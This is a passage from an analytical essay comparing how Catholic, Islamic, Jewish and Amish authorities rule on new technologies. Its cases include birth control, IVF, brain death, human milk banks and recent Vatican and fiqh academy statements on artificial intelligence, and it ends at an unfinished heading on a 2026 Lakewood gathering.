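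Paul VI received the commission's results in mid-1966 and gave no ruling for two years. In April 1967 the National Catholic Reporter published the leaked texts. Many Catholics learned from them that most of the commission favoured change, and they expected the pope to agree.

Paul VI sought the views of bishops at a synod as well as those of the commission, according to Gilfredo Marengo, a theologian who later studied the Vatican archives. Marengo wrote that the pope "never thought of proceeding alone". But the National Catholic Reporter remarks in its account of his research that consulting people is not the same as holding a vote.

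### Why Paul VI rejected the majority view

In *Humanae Vitae* (1968), Paul VI taught that every sexual act between a husband and wife must remain open to new life. He held that sex has two meanings, uniting the couple and producing children, which people may not deliberately separate. He allowed couples to limit sex to infertile days because this uses a natural cycle rather than blocking it. He explicitly rejected the majority's argument that a fruitful marriage could justify individual acts of contraception.

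He said he set the commission's conclusions aside because its members had not reached complete agreement and because some of their arguments departed from what the Church had constantly taught.

The first reason is weak because a commission of more than 70 people was never likely to agree completely, and requiring complete agreement lets a few members preserve the existing rule. Amish members who want to lift a ban face a similar burden, but they at least know beforehand that the district wants unity.

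The second, more serious reason is that Paul VI believed he had no authority to reverse a teaching that popes had repeated so consistently. On that view, the vote count was irrelevant, and so was much of the couples' testimony, because a rule can be true even if it is hard to keep. His defenders also think events proved him right. The National Catholic Register's *Humanae Vitae* calls the encyclical prophetic about the dangers of a contraceptive culture, and argues that the commission's final report already reflected a general rejection of Church authority.

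Critics reply that the pope's distinction between methods is hard to defend. A couple who use a calendar and a couple who take a pill both intend to avoid a pregnancy, and may have the same reasons. If the first couple's marriage can be generous and open to children overall, it is unclear why the second couple's cannot. Others object to the procedure. *Conscience* argues that the Vatican had set up the commission to contain the debate, and that Paul VI "completely ignored" its work. The second charge goes too far, since *Humanae Vitae* discusses the commission and answers its main argument.

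If Paul VI thought he had no power to change the rule, the commission probably could not have told him anything about it that mattered. It might have helped with the narrower question it began with, whether the pill was contraception in the forbidden sense or something closer to the infertile days, because doctors had relevant knowledge about ovulation. But the members moved from classifying the pill to revising the rule, where the pope thought he could not use their advice.

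### Dissent after 1968

When the Vatican theologian Ferdinando Lambruschini presented *Humanae Vitae* to the press, he said it was not an infallible statement. Ford and Grisez argued in 1978 that the ban on contraception was infallible because bishops around the world had taught it in agreement for centuries. Most theologians have not accepted this argument, so Catholics still disagree about how much authority the teaching has, as well as about its content.

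Theologians at the Catholic University of America published a dissenting statement within a day or so of the encyclical's release. Canada's bishops did not reject the teaching, but said that Catholics who had sincerely tried and failed to follow it could in good conscience do what honestly seemed right to them. *The Documents of the Papal Commission on Birth Control*, an article from the time, divides Catholic opinion into three groups. Some treated the pope's decision as definitive, some accepted it but deplored the punishment of priests who did not, and others thought it was wrong and wanted it reversed.

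The Church enforced the ruling mainly against people who taught or preached in its name. In Washington, Cardinal Patrick O'Boyle restricted the ministry of about 40 priests who had publicly defended couples' freedom of conscience. In 1986 the Vatican declared that Charles Curran, who had led the theologians' protest, could no longer teach as a Catholic theologian. Nobody could supervise married couples in the same way. EBSCO's *Pope Paul VI Issues Encyclical on Birth Control* notes that many of them disregarded the ruling.

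### In vitro fertilisation and the nature of an act

In Catholic moral theology, whether an act is right depends on what the person does, their intention and the circumstances. A good intention cannot justify an act that is wrong in itself. For example, framing an innocent man to stop a riot is wrong even if it saves lives.

In *Donum Vitae*, Ratzinger and Bovone applied this reasoning to IVF and made two objections. The first was that clinics discarded, froze or experimented on embryos. A clinic could in principle avoid this, so they also considered what they called the simple case, in which a married couple use their own egg and sperm and no embryo is lost. They still judged the procedure wrong, because a technician's work replaces the couple's sexual union as the cause of the child's life. In their view, this treats the child as a product and puts technology in control of a person's origin.

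Ratzinger and Bovone objected that IVF allows procreation without sex, the reverse of the objection in *Humanae Vitae* that contraception allows sex without procreation. They recognised that couples want a child for good reasons and insisted that people must welcome every child, however conceived, but neither point changed their judgment of IVF. Evidence that IVF children grow up healthy and loved does not refute their argument, since they never predicted otherwise.

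In practice, Catholic authorities ask whether a technique helps the sexual act or replaces it. Surgery to open a blocked fallopian tube passes this test, and IVF fails. Gamete intrafallopian transfer (GIFT) is harder to classify. In the version meant for Catholics, the couple have intercourse using a perforated condom, which keeps some of the sperm. A doctor then places the sperm and an egg in a thin tube, separated by an air bubble, and releases both into the woman's body, where fertilisation may happen. Some theologians say this assists intercourse, while others say the doctor has replaced it. The Vatican has neither approved nor condemned GIFT, and couples may follow either opinion. Rabbis have similar arguments about the delay in a Sabbath scooter, but the Zomet Institute has to seek a decisor's approval, whereas Catholic couples can go ahead without a Vatican ruling.

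Critics of the ruling repeated the majority's 1966 argument. The Jesuit Richard McCormick thought that love and procreation belong together in a marriage as a whole, so a couple who use IVF have not separated them. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the act or the marriage, and further facts about the technique are unlikely to resolve that disagreement. The Catholic university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, has continued to offer IVF despite the ruling.

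Twenty years later, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith issued *Dignitas Personae* (2008) to update *Donum Vitae*, and asked Catholics to give it religious assent. *Dignitas Personae* applied the same principles to techniques that had since become available. Clinics had by then accumulated thousands of frozen embryos. The Congregation objected to destroying them, using them in research or giving them to infertile couples, and called their situation an injustice that nobody could resolve.

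### Antiqua et Nova

The method that worked for IVF, judging an act by its nature, is difficult to apply to AI. IVF is a procedure with one purpose, while the same chatbot can translate a prayer or help somebody commit fraud. An authority can condemn the fraud, but that gives it little basis for judging the chatbot.

Vatican bodies had been publishing statements on AI for several years before the note *Antiqua et nova* appeared in January 2025. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that Microsoft and IBM also signed, and Pope Francis devoted his World Day of Peace message for 2024 to AI. Filipović's paper, also titled *Antiqua et nova*, explains that the note summarises these earlier statements. *AI and the Vatican* contrasts the note with the doctrinal office's usual ones, which correct errors or reaffirm teachings under attack.

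*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the doctrinal office and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, first classifies AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, because human intelligence involves a body, relationships and a search for truth. It concludes that people remain responsible for what a system does. On this basis, it firmly rejects a few particular uses, including passing off an AI system as a person to deceive someone and letting a machine choose to kill a human being.

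For everything else, *Antiqua et Nova* says people should look at each application in its context and ask whether it serves human dignity and the common good. It accepts that people cannot always predict a technology's effects at the start, and calls for responses at every level of society as those effects become clearer. It bases this on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well, so families, companies and governments each have their own part. Amish districts also watch what a device does before judging it, but they have a fixed date for returning to the question, and the note does not set one.

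### The commission and the encyclical of 2026

On 3 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV approved a new body to study and coordinate the Vatican's work on AI. Its founding document, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), names it the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its members represent seven Vatican bodies: the dicasteries for doctrine, culture and education, communication, and human development, and the pontifical academies for life, of sciences, and of social sciences. The head of each body chooses its representative, and only the pope can approve a change in the list. The human development dicastery, led by Cardinal Michael Czerny, coordinates the commission for the first year. The pope will then give the role to one of the seven bodies for another year.

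Under its founding document, this commission's members share information about their AI projects, including policies for using AI inside the Vatican. Unlike the commission on birth control, it was not asked to recommend a moral ruling. It also reserves no places for ordinary users of AI, whereas Paul VI reserved places for married couples on the birth control commission.

The commission also could not have advised Leo on his encyclical about AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May, three days after Czerny signed the commission's founding document. The commission first met on 17 June, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). People from its member bodies may have helped separately. Encyclicals are published without a record of votes like the one that leaked in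 1967, so outsiders can say little about whose advice the pope took. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Leo broke with precedent by presenting the text himself, on a panel with theologians and a co-founder of Anthropic. The other panelists did not necessarily contribute to the text.

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) addresses how to safeguard the human person in the time of AI. Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and industry that began modern Catholic social teaching, and the P2P Foundation Wiki's entry on *Magnifica Humanitas* quotes a description of it as deliberately continuing that tradition. This affects what kind of ruling to expect, because social encyclicals mostly describe what a just society requires and seldom specify which machines Catholics may use.

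Leo insists that AI must not undermine human dignity, and supports government regulation of the companies that make it. Durham University's *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (2026) describes the encyclical as neither against technology nor against industry. It adds that Leo wants decisions about the morality of new technologies to be made in public, with more people taking part, rather than in private boardrooms. He is asking technology companies to allow more participation in their decisions than Church procedure requires a pope to allow in his.

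Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, told the National Catholic Register (*'A Hopeful Document'*) that the encyclical does not decide whether AI as such is good or bad. He reads it as a call for people to examine their own relationship to the technology. Carozza has a tie to the industry, as co-chair of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, but his reading fits the approach of *Antiqua et Nova*. The grades of teaching also leave room for disagreement. A Catholic owes religious submission to the principle that machines must serve human dignity, but two Catholics who accept it can reasonably disagree about whether a particular AI law would help.

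More specific guidance may come from the commission. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reports that the commission meets about once a month and wants to hear from dioceses in different countries about what they already do. Czerny said in December that "we are just getting started". He hopes to propose guidelines for the Vatican and local churches to help administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well. The founding document gives the commission no power to bind a diocese, so its guidelines will be advice there unless the pope gives them more authority or the local bishop turns them into rules.

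## How Islamic jurists and fiqh academies rule on a technology

No single authority rules for all Muslims, so a Muslim who is unsure about a technology usually asks a mufti, a jurist qualified to answer questions of Islamic law. The mufti's answer, called a fatwa, is normally only advice, unlike a judge's verdict, which binds the parties to a case. Someone who doubts a fatwa may ask another mufti. In recent decades, standing bodies of jurists called fiqh academies (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence) have also issued joint resolutions on questions that a single mufti would struggle to answer.

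### How a jurist makes a fatwa

Suppose a shopper asks a mufti whether she may eat cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells. The mufti first has to understand the product, including where the cells come from and what the company feeds them.

Next he classifies it under an existing legal category, a step called *takyif*. A saying of the Prophet treats flesh cut from a living animal as carrion, which Muslims may not eat. If cells taken from a live cow are like such flesh, the meat is forbidden. If they have changed into a new substance, or were never "flesh", the meat may be lawful.

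The third step is to find the ruling for that category in the Quran, the reports about the Prophet and the work of earlier jurists. If these don't settle the matter, the jurist has to reason from them to a new ruling, a process called *ijtihad*. *Collective Ijtihad* (2024), by Hossam Sabry of Al-Azhar University in Egypt, defines it as a jurist's utmost effort to infer a rule "with a degree of probability". Since the result is only probable, another qualified jurist can reach a different one without defying the law.

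Finally, the mufti applies the ruling to the person who asked, considering her needs and local custom. He may tell her that cultivated meat is lawful in general but that the brand she has in mind is not, because of the medium the company grows it in.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled on cultivated meat in May 2025, in a resolution printed in its newsletter, *Academy News* (2025). The resolution allows cells from a living animal of a lawful kind, so the academy evidently did not class them as carrion. The growth medium may not contain prohibited substances such as flowing blood or pig gelatin. A credible specialised authority must supervise the process, and companies must tell consumers what they need to know.

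### The principles that matter for new technology

Jurists presume that objects and dealings are lawful, so anyone who objects to a machine must show a reason to forbid it. A new form of worship, by contrast, needs support from the sources.

People who object to a technology usually point to harm. Jurists weigh its benefits and harms according to the aims of the law, which are traditionally to protect religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. The Academy's 2025 resolution on digital games permits playing them as long as they do not damage any of these five, contain forbidden elements, or lead people to neglect their duties.

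Necessity can permit something that is otherwise forbidden. A starving person may eat pork, but only enough to survive. By the same reasoning, many jurists let a patient take a medicine with a forbidden ingredient if no lawful substitute exists.

Jurists can also forbid something harmless in itself because it tends to lead to something forbidden. They call this blocking the means, and a classic example is a ban on selling weapons during civil strife. Almost any device can lead to harm, so a ruling depends heavily on how likely the jurist thinks the harm is. Two jurists who accept the same principles can disagree about a technology because they predict different consequences.

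### Why jurists began to decide together

Sabry argues that modern questions are too complex for a mufti to answer alone, because most muftis trained only in religious subjects and cannot judge a financial product or a medical test. Some answer callers on live programmes within minutes, and some people issue fatwas without proper qualifications. He proposes collective ijtihad, in which jurists and technical experts study a question together. He thinks a group is less likely to err because one member may notice what another has missed. This is plausible if members know different things and feel free to say them.

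The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, is one of the leading fiqh academies. According to its *History of the Academy*, it began with a resolution of an Islamic summit in 1981. It belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), an association of 57 states. Its statute (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2020) sets out its procedure. The secretary-general prepares the agenda and commissions papers from jurists and specialists, and a small steering committee, the Bureau, approves the agenda and the choice of researchers. At the session, doctors, economists or engineers explain the facts and join the debate, but only the Academy's active members vote.

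The chair then picks a drafting committee from those members. At the latest session, held in Putrajaya, Malaysia, from 30 November to 3 December 2026, the drafters' task was to combine the research and the debate with scriptural evidence, legal maxims and the aims of the law, according to the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 (2026). A meeting is valid only if a majority of the active members attend, and most resolutions pass by a majority of those voting. The chair decides tied votes.

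These sessions are large and short. The Somali National News Agency (2025) reported that about 230 scholars and experts would discuss 187 papers, the most in the Academy's history, during five days in Doha in May 2025. That left less than half a day for each of the session's 12 resolutions, so much of the work has to happen beforehand, in the papers and at seminars. For example, the Academy had already held a seminar on cultivated meat with Saudi Arabia's food and drug regulator. When members aren't ready to rule, they can defer a question for more research, as they did in Doha with eating insects, stunning animals before slaughter, and certain fees and payments on loans.

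### Who sits on the Academy and whom it binds

Each OIC state nominates one scholar. The Academy's council, made up of all its active members, appoints the nominees, or the Bureau does so between sessions. If the Bureau dislikes a nominee, it can ask the OIC's secretary-general to request another. The council may also elect members from elsewhere, including from Muslim minorities in other countries, but they may not exceed a third of the total. All members must be specialists in Islamic law and have mastered Arabic, and the statute requires the Academy to represent the different schools of law.

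*Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation* (Grundmann, 2004), a study of two academies' rulings, describes the Academy's decisions as non-binding recommendations that carry no sanctions. The Academy has since claimed more authority. In its 2025 resolution on Islamic finance, it calls its rulings a "supreme Sharī‘ah reference" for OIC states and Muslim communities everywhere and tells the religious boards of Islamic banks to comply, though it cannot force them to. A resolution becomes enforceable only when a government writes it into law or a regulator adopts it. A national fatwa body can also give a resolution weight in its own country, as Jordan's Iftaa' Board did in 1988 with the Academy's ruling on brain death.

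### Brain death

A ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working. By the early 1980s, hospitals in the Middle East had more of these machines and could transplant organs more successfully. In the Gulf states, where accidental deaths had risen sharply, about half of those who died had serious brainstem injuries, according to Grundmann. Doctors wanted to know when they could switch off a ventilator, and whether they could remove organs first. Kuwait's ministry of religious affairs approved switching off ventilators after brain death in 1981, but reversed its decision three years later because it doubted the diagnosis was reliable.

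The Academy took up the question in December 1985. In its first resolution on *Life-Support Equipment* (1985), it found several points still unclear, postponed a decision to the next session, and asked its staff to summarise the work of a Kuwaiti organisation of Muslim medical scientists.

When the members met again in Amman in October 1986, many of the jurists started from the traditional view that people die when their breathing and circulation stop for good. Some feared that a patient who only seemed dead might revive, and cited the Companions of the Cave, young men in the Quran who sleep for centuries and wake up. Others suspected that doctors who wanted organs would diagnose death too readily. The doctors answered that the brain decays so quickly after brain death that nobody could recover. They added that keeping brain-dead patients on machines distressed families and took beds from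 patients who could be saved. M. M. al-Salami, a former mufti of Tunisia, argued that jurists had to keep revising their understanding of death as knowledge grew.

In *Life-Support Equipment* (1986), a majority decided that a person is legally dead if either of two signs is present. The first is that the heart and breathing have irreversibly stopped. The second is that all brain activity has irreversibly stopped and, as Hussain (2022) quotes the further condition, "the brain has started to degenerate". Doctors must confirm either sign. All the legal effects of death then begin, and doctors may disconnect the ventilator even if it is still keeping the heart beating.

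The academy of the Muslim World League, a separate organisation based in Mecca, ruled differently in 1987. It also let doctors switch off the ventilator if three of them agreed that the brain had irreversibly failed, but it held that the legal effects of death begin only when the heart and breathing have stopped.

Suppose doctors diagnose brain death in a man on Monday, his son dies in a road accident on Tuesday, and the man's heart stops on Wednesday. Under the 1986 resolution the father died on Monday, so the son inherits from him and passes that share to his own heirs. Under the League's ruling the father was still alive on Tuesday, so he inherits from the son, and a surgeon who removed his heart that day would have taken it from a living man. The two academies could still agree about withdrawing the ventilator, because a doctor may stop a futile treatment without first declaring the patient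 dead.

Grundmann says the League accepted brain death as one possible way to establish death, while Hussain counts its ruling as a rejection. Hussain's reading seems better, since the ruling doesn't yet allow the patient's estate to be divided, which means the patient is not legally dead. Hussain also points out that the 1986 resolution requires the brain to have started to degenerate, a criterion that no country's doctors use to define brain death. A hospital's ordinary diagnosis may therefore not meet the criteria in the resolution, which supporters of transplants cite.

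The 1986 resolution had much more influence than the League's. Several states later recognised brain death in law, and in 1995 Saudi Arabia transplanted 274 organs from brain-dead patients. Grundmann thinks later writers mostly ignored the League's version because it was no use to transplant surgeons. In Egypt, however, influential jurists rejected brain death, and their opposition kept it out of the law through the 1990s. Academy members repeated the old objections at a 1988 session on transplants, but the Academy kept its definition. The League's academy published only its conclusion, but the Academy also published its papers and debates in detail, so later jurists can see which objections its majority overrode.

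The decision is still hard for relatives. *Islamic Perspectives on Brain Death* (Padela and Rashid, 2023) describes how families are confused when doctors tell them that someone whose heart is still beating has died.

### Human milk banks

Islamic law treats a woman who breastfeeds another woman's baby as a kind of mother to that child. This bond, called milk kinship, bars the child from later marrying her or her children, as kinship by birth would. *Human Milk-Based Industry in the Muslim World* (2019) mentions disputes among jurists over how much milk and how many feeds create the bond. A milk bank collects donations from many women and may mix them, so a man and his milk sister could marry without knowing they are related.

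In *Human Milk Banks* (1985), the Academy considered two studies, then prohibited milk banks in the Muslim world and forbade feeding their milk to a Muslim child. It gave three reasons. The banks had run into technical problems in the West and were losing popularity there. They would cause confusion about who was related to whom. And in Muslim societies, a baby who needed milk could get it directly from another woman. The second reason is a case of blocking the means, because giving a hungry baby another woman's milk is otherwise lawful. The other two are claims about conditions in 1985, which could change. Milk banks have since become more common, and hospitals now save babies born much earlier, who may be too weak to suckle.

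Other jurists had classified the practice differently. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an influential Egyptian-born scholar, had already issued a fatwa permitting milk banks. Jurists in Muslim countries largely rejected it, but it gained acceptance for Muslims in the West, where such banks already existed. MUIS, Singapore's Islamic council, quotes a fatwa that allows the children to marry because nobody can establish kinship with a donor who can't be identified. The Academy, by contrast, regards not knowing the donor as the danger.

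The Academy returned to the question at a symposium of jurists and doctors in Jeddah in May 2023. *Recommendations of IIFA Symposium on Feeding Premature Babies* (2023) says that nobody may knowingly feed a premature baby milk from women whom the parents cannot identify. But it also notes that modern technology has made it easy to tell parents who the donors are. If so, hospital records could prevent the confusion the Academy feared in 1985.

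The Academy's council followed with *Resolution No. 264 (9/26)* (2025), which confirms the old ban but in effect makes an exception for milk from identified donors. It says that feeding is especially important for premature babies, and calls on authorities to pass laws on donated milk that protect both the babies' lives and their milk kinship. Companies that make medicines from such milk must let families know who the donors are.

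The resolution lets donors insist that nobody disclose their identities, even though families need those identities to avoid a forbidden marriage. The symposium's wording suggests a solution. It spoke of not *publishing* information about the donor, so the parents could know her name and keep it private. But the council left out the symposium's explicit ban on donors unknown to the parents, so a hospital with only the final text would have to work out for itself whether it may accept an anonymous donation.

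Muslim countries also don't have to wait for the Academy. Samaa TV reports that Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, an official advisory body, approved milk banks on the condition that legislation came first and that the council helped shape it.

### Resolution 258 on artificial intelligence

The Academy ruled on AI at the same session in Doha. *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a modern technology that simulates human intelligence and brings many benefits along with some potential harms. Its development and use are permitted by default, on six conditions:

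1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

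Because technologies are permitted by default, a Muslim programmer does not have to wonder whether building a machine that imitates thought is forbidden in itself, and anyone who wants to ban a particular system has to give a reason.

The conditions work best where Islamic law already has a clear rule. A program that sells interest-bearing loans fails the first condition because jurists already forbid interest, and the same loan from a human clerk would be equally forbidden. In harder cases the conditions can conflict. A police force that wants to scan faces in a crowd could appeal to the fifth condition, and the people in the crowd could appeal to the fourth. The Academy does not rank the two or say who should choose between them. It also does not say how transparent a medical system has to be if its makers cannot fully explain its diagnoses, or whether a Muslim may rely on a chatbot's fatwa.

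The ruling on cultivated meat, from the same week, is much easier to apply than the AI resolution. An inspector can check a growth medium for pig gelatin, and the Academy required a specialised authority to supervise production. The AI resolution includes no comparable test or supervisor.

It was reasonable to keep the resolution general. Cultivated meat is one kind of product, while AI includes systems for translating, trading shares and aiming weapons, and detailed rules for all of them would soon be out of date. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* leaves most applications to case-by-case judgment for similar reasons. On this view, the resolution begins a ruling that muftis and governments have to complete. Applying the six conditions to even one real system would still have helped them.

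The Academy recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. This is a question of takyif. If an automated trader loses a client's savings, a jurist who classes it as a tool will look for a person or company to pay. If it were a legal person, it might owe the money itself, but it could pay only if it owned assets. Another resolution from Doha explains the presumption of continuity, under which an earlier ruling stands until there is evidence for changing it. Here, that presumption would leave responsibility with people and companies until the Academy decides otherwise. AI was on the agenda again in Putrajaya, and Youm7 reported on 3 December 2026 that committees were drafting the session's resolutions.

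### How Shia Muslims choose a jurist

Most Shia Muslims follow a different procedure, in which an adult who is not a jurist chooses a senior one, called a *marja*, and must follow his rulings in practical matters. Believers should choose the most learned jurist, normally a living one, and they usually rely on knowledgeable people to identify him. A marja's ruling therefore binds those who have chosen him but may not bind other believers.

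The fasting month of Ramadan ends when people see the new crescent moon, and jurists disagree about whether seeing it through a telescope counts. Ali al-Sistani, based in Najaf in Iraq, ruled that the crescent has to be visible to the naked eye. Ali Khamenei, who became Iran's supreme leader in 1989, also accepted a sighting through a telescope. When the crescent is too faint to see without one, two people in the same household may agree about where the moon is but end the fast on different days, each correctly following his or her own marja.

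### Criticisms of the academies

Sabry favours collective ijtihad but lists weaknesses in the bodies that practise it, including a lack of independence, politicised membership, poor contact between academies and the absence of women members.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's statute shows why there is worry about its independence. Governments nominate most of the members and supply much of the budget, and their foreign ministers can amend the statute. The OIC's secretary-general appoints the Academy's secretary-general. The Maldives' minister for Islamic affairs became a member while in office. The council can also expel a member by a two-thirds vote for publishing an opinion "weakening the Islamic position" on a matter of general concern to Muslims, unless the member retracts it. A jurist might reasonably hesitate to criticise a government's use of AI for surveillance, for example,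 and the conditions in Resolution 258 are vague enough that jurists can avoid such criticism.

The Academy can reply that the same statute says it works in full independence from OIC states. No single government among the 57 can easily dictate a result, and in the 1986 debate members argued hard with the doctors and with each other. Individual muftis also face pressure, since many work for a state or a bank. These points are fair, but they are stronger for brain death, where few governments had much at stake, than for a technology that governments want to use.

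The Somali National News Agency reported that the Academy's secretary-general, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, noted the significant participation of women scholars at the Doha session, which was about to rule on breast milk. Attending and writing papers does not mean having a vote, however. The statute's membership criteria do not exclude women, so any of the 57 states could nominate one without a rule change.

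## How members' opinions and conduct affect the rulings

These procedures mostly apply an authority's values. A decisor does not poll his community before he rules, and neither the pope nor a fiqh academy needs ordinary believers' votes. Amish members have a say, but they mostly assent to rules they grew up with. But Jewish, Islamic and Catholic authorities have doctrines about when to take believers' practice into account. Each doctrine has limits, so people cannot abolish a rule just by breaking it often.

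### Practice in Jewish law

The Talmud records a disagreement over which blessing to say when drinking water. One rabbi asks another what the law is and is told to go out and see what the people do. Rabbis who rule on Jewish law still quote this advice when the texts leave a question open and observant Jews have already settled on a practice.

Under another doctrine, rabbis may not impose a new prohibition on the community unless most people can keep it. The Talmud applies this to an old ban on oil made by non-Jews. A later court found that the ban had never spread to most Jews and permitted the oil. Maimonides made it a general rule that a later court may cancel a decree that most of the community never adopted, even if that court has lesser standing than the one that issued it.

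These doctrines apply only to unsettled questions and rules that rabbis made, so the biblical ban on lighting fires on the Sabbath would stand even if everyone in a town broke it. They also count only the practice of people who try to keep the law, so a decisor has to choose whom to observe before considering what they do.

Rabbis sometimes say nothing about a rule that people will certainly go on breaking, because the Talmud teaches that in some cases it is better for them to break it in ignorance than in defiance. An outsider may easily mistake that silence for permission.

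### Custom in Islamic law

A basic maxim of Islamic law is that custom (*'urf*) is an arbiter. For example, the law normally forbids selling goods that do not exist yet. But because people so commonly ordered shoes and pots from craftsmen before they were made, jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four main Sunni schools, accepted such orders.

A custom counts only if it is common and already established when people rely on it, and it does not apply if the parties to a contract agree on something else. It also cannot override a clear text. Many Muslims pay interest on loans, but a jurist who thinks the Quran forbids interest will not treat that as a reason to allow it. Custom therefore has most influence on details, such as which actions complete a sale.

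### The sense of the faithful

*Lumen Gentium* teaches that the whole body of Catholics, from the bishops to the laity, cannot be mistaken when they agree on a matter of faith. Theologians call the shared instinct behind this agreement the sense of the faithful. The English theologian John Henry Newman argued in 1859 that the Church should consult lay people about doctrine as one consults a barometer about the weather. He meant treating their belief as evidence of what the Church has always taught, not asking their permission. He pointed to the fourth century, when in his view ordinary Catholics kept believing in the divinity of Christ while many bishops wavered.

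In *Sensus Fidei in the Life of the Church* (2014), the Vatican's International Theological Commission distinguished the sense of the faithful from majority opinion. It said that to share in this sense, a person needs certain dispositions, including taking part in the life of the Church and being willing to accept the magisterium. The last condition is nearly circular, since Catholics who reject a teaching can lose their standing as witnesses because they reject it. But the commission also accepted that when many believers resist a teaching, the reason may be weak faith or too little consultation by the authorities.

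Theologians also disagree about reception, meaning whether the people a teaching or law addresses accept it. The First Vatican Council ruled in 1870 that a pope's solemn definitions do not depend on the Church's consent. The French theologian Yves Congar argued that reception shows that a decision benefits the community but does not make it valid. Church law gives practice more weight. Under certain conditions, a custom that contradicts a Church law can replace it after thirty years, though no custom can override divine law. Defenders of the ban on contraception consider it divine law, so in their view it cannot lapse, however many people ignore it.

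### Catholics and contraception

In the United States, very few Catholic women have kept to the family planning methods the Church allows. *Countering Conventional Wisdom* (2011), by Rachel Jones and Joerg Dreweke, reports that 98 per cent of Catholic women who had ever had sex had at some time used a method other than natural family planning, the Church's term for restricting sex to infertile days. Jones and Dreweke analysed the federal government's National Survey of Family Growth, which interviewed 7,356 women aged 15 to 44 between 2006 and 2008. They wrote the report for the Guttmacher Institute, which supports access to contraception.

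The 98 per cent figure, which campaigners often quote, includes women who used a condom once, years earlier, and women who rarely go to church. Current use is a better measure. Among sexually active Catholic women who were not pregnant or trying to be, only about 2 per cent relied on natural family planning. The figure was much the same for those who went to church at least once a month.

American Catholics' opinions on contraception largely match their conduct. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 8 per cent of Catholics, and 13 per cent of those who attended Mass weekly, said that using contraceptives was morally wrong. Most of these Catholics therefore do not believe in the rule, rather than believing in it and failing to live up to it. The Vatican has not changed the rule in almost sixty years.

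### Forbidden phones among the Amish

Ems met Amish people who owned phones that their churches forbid, but this evidence is harder to interpret. She interviewed influential members, so her interviews show that leaders know about the practice, but they don't show how common it is.

One of her closest contacts was Noah, a 57-year-old businessman and minister who used a smartphone, email and text messages and had a Facebook account. He thought that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. He tried to set a good example, asked others to hold him accountable, and was prepared to admit when he had gone wrong.

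Ems rejects the charge of hypocrisy against ministers like Noah, who are supposed to enforce the rules. On her account, members are free to choose tools that suit their work, and they discuss these choices with their families and churches without writing them into the Ordnung, so departures from the rules can be understood as tolerated experiments.

Ems's reading fits Noah, who used his phone openly enough for others to criticise him. It fits someone who hides a phone much less well, because a district cannot learn from a trial it does not know about. Leaders also have a motive to describe rule-breaking as experiment, particularly when they break the rules themselves. Both kinds of phone owner probably exist, and they differ in whether their neighbours know and whether they would stop if the church asked.

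### From banning the internet to filtering it

Haredi Jews don't hold members' meetings to test rules, and much of their leaders' policy on the internet has followed what people were already doing. In January 2000, according to the Jewish journal Sapir, 29 Haredi rabbis issued a ban that called the internet "the greatest menace ever to face Jewish culture". In May 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a baseball stadium in New York, to hear rabbis speak against the internet.

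Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who has written a book about technology in Haredi communities, told Keene in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the original goal in 2012 was a total ban. The leaders soon saw that this was impossible, and filtering became the compromise. Companies began to sell "kosher" devices that either filtered the internet or had no browser. A ban could not work partly because online selling suits Haredi families, since men can trade anonymously and women can work from home.

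Some communities enforce the compromise through their schools. The Forward describes a notice in one village of Hasidim, Haredi Jews who belong to dynasties, each led by a rebbe. The notice allowed men a filtered smartphone if their business required one, allowed women only a basic phone, and required home computers to stay offline. The school would accept children only if their parents listed every device they owned and signed a declaration that their phones met the rules.

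Surveys suggest that most Haredim in Israel use the internet, although their leaders disapprove of it. The Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) reports a telephone survey of 795 Haredim from various factions, in which about 80 per cent said they used the internet in daily life. The Israel Democracy Institute put regular use at 66 per cent, according to JNS. The margin of error for a random sample of 795 is only about three percentage points either way, so the two surveys probably differed in whom they reached or what they counted as use. Some respondents in both surveys may also not have admitted to using the internet because of their leaders' disapproval. Wrobel's *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* adds that young people's access remained limited.

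These figures show that a total ban would have failed, but they are a poor measure of obedience to the rule that replaced it, because many rabbis now allow people to work online through an approved filter.

In December 2025 the rebbe of the Karlin-Stolin dynasty openly told followers near Jerusalem that an outright ban on smartphones was no longer realistic, VINnews' *‘Like Driving a Car’* (2025) reports. "It's impossible to get by without them," he said, so he insisted on filters. He compared smartphones to cars, which are dangerous too, but which nobody forbids. He also told newly married men not to rush out and buy a smartphone. His argument resembles the Talmudic rule about decrees because both start from what people can manage.

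### The Lakewood gathering of January 2026

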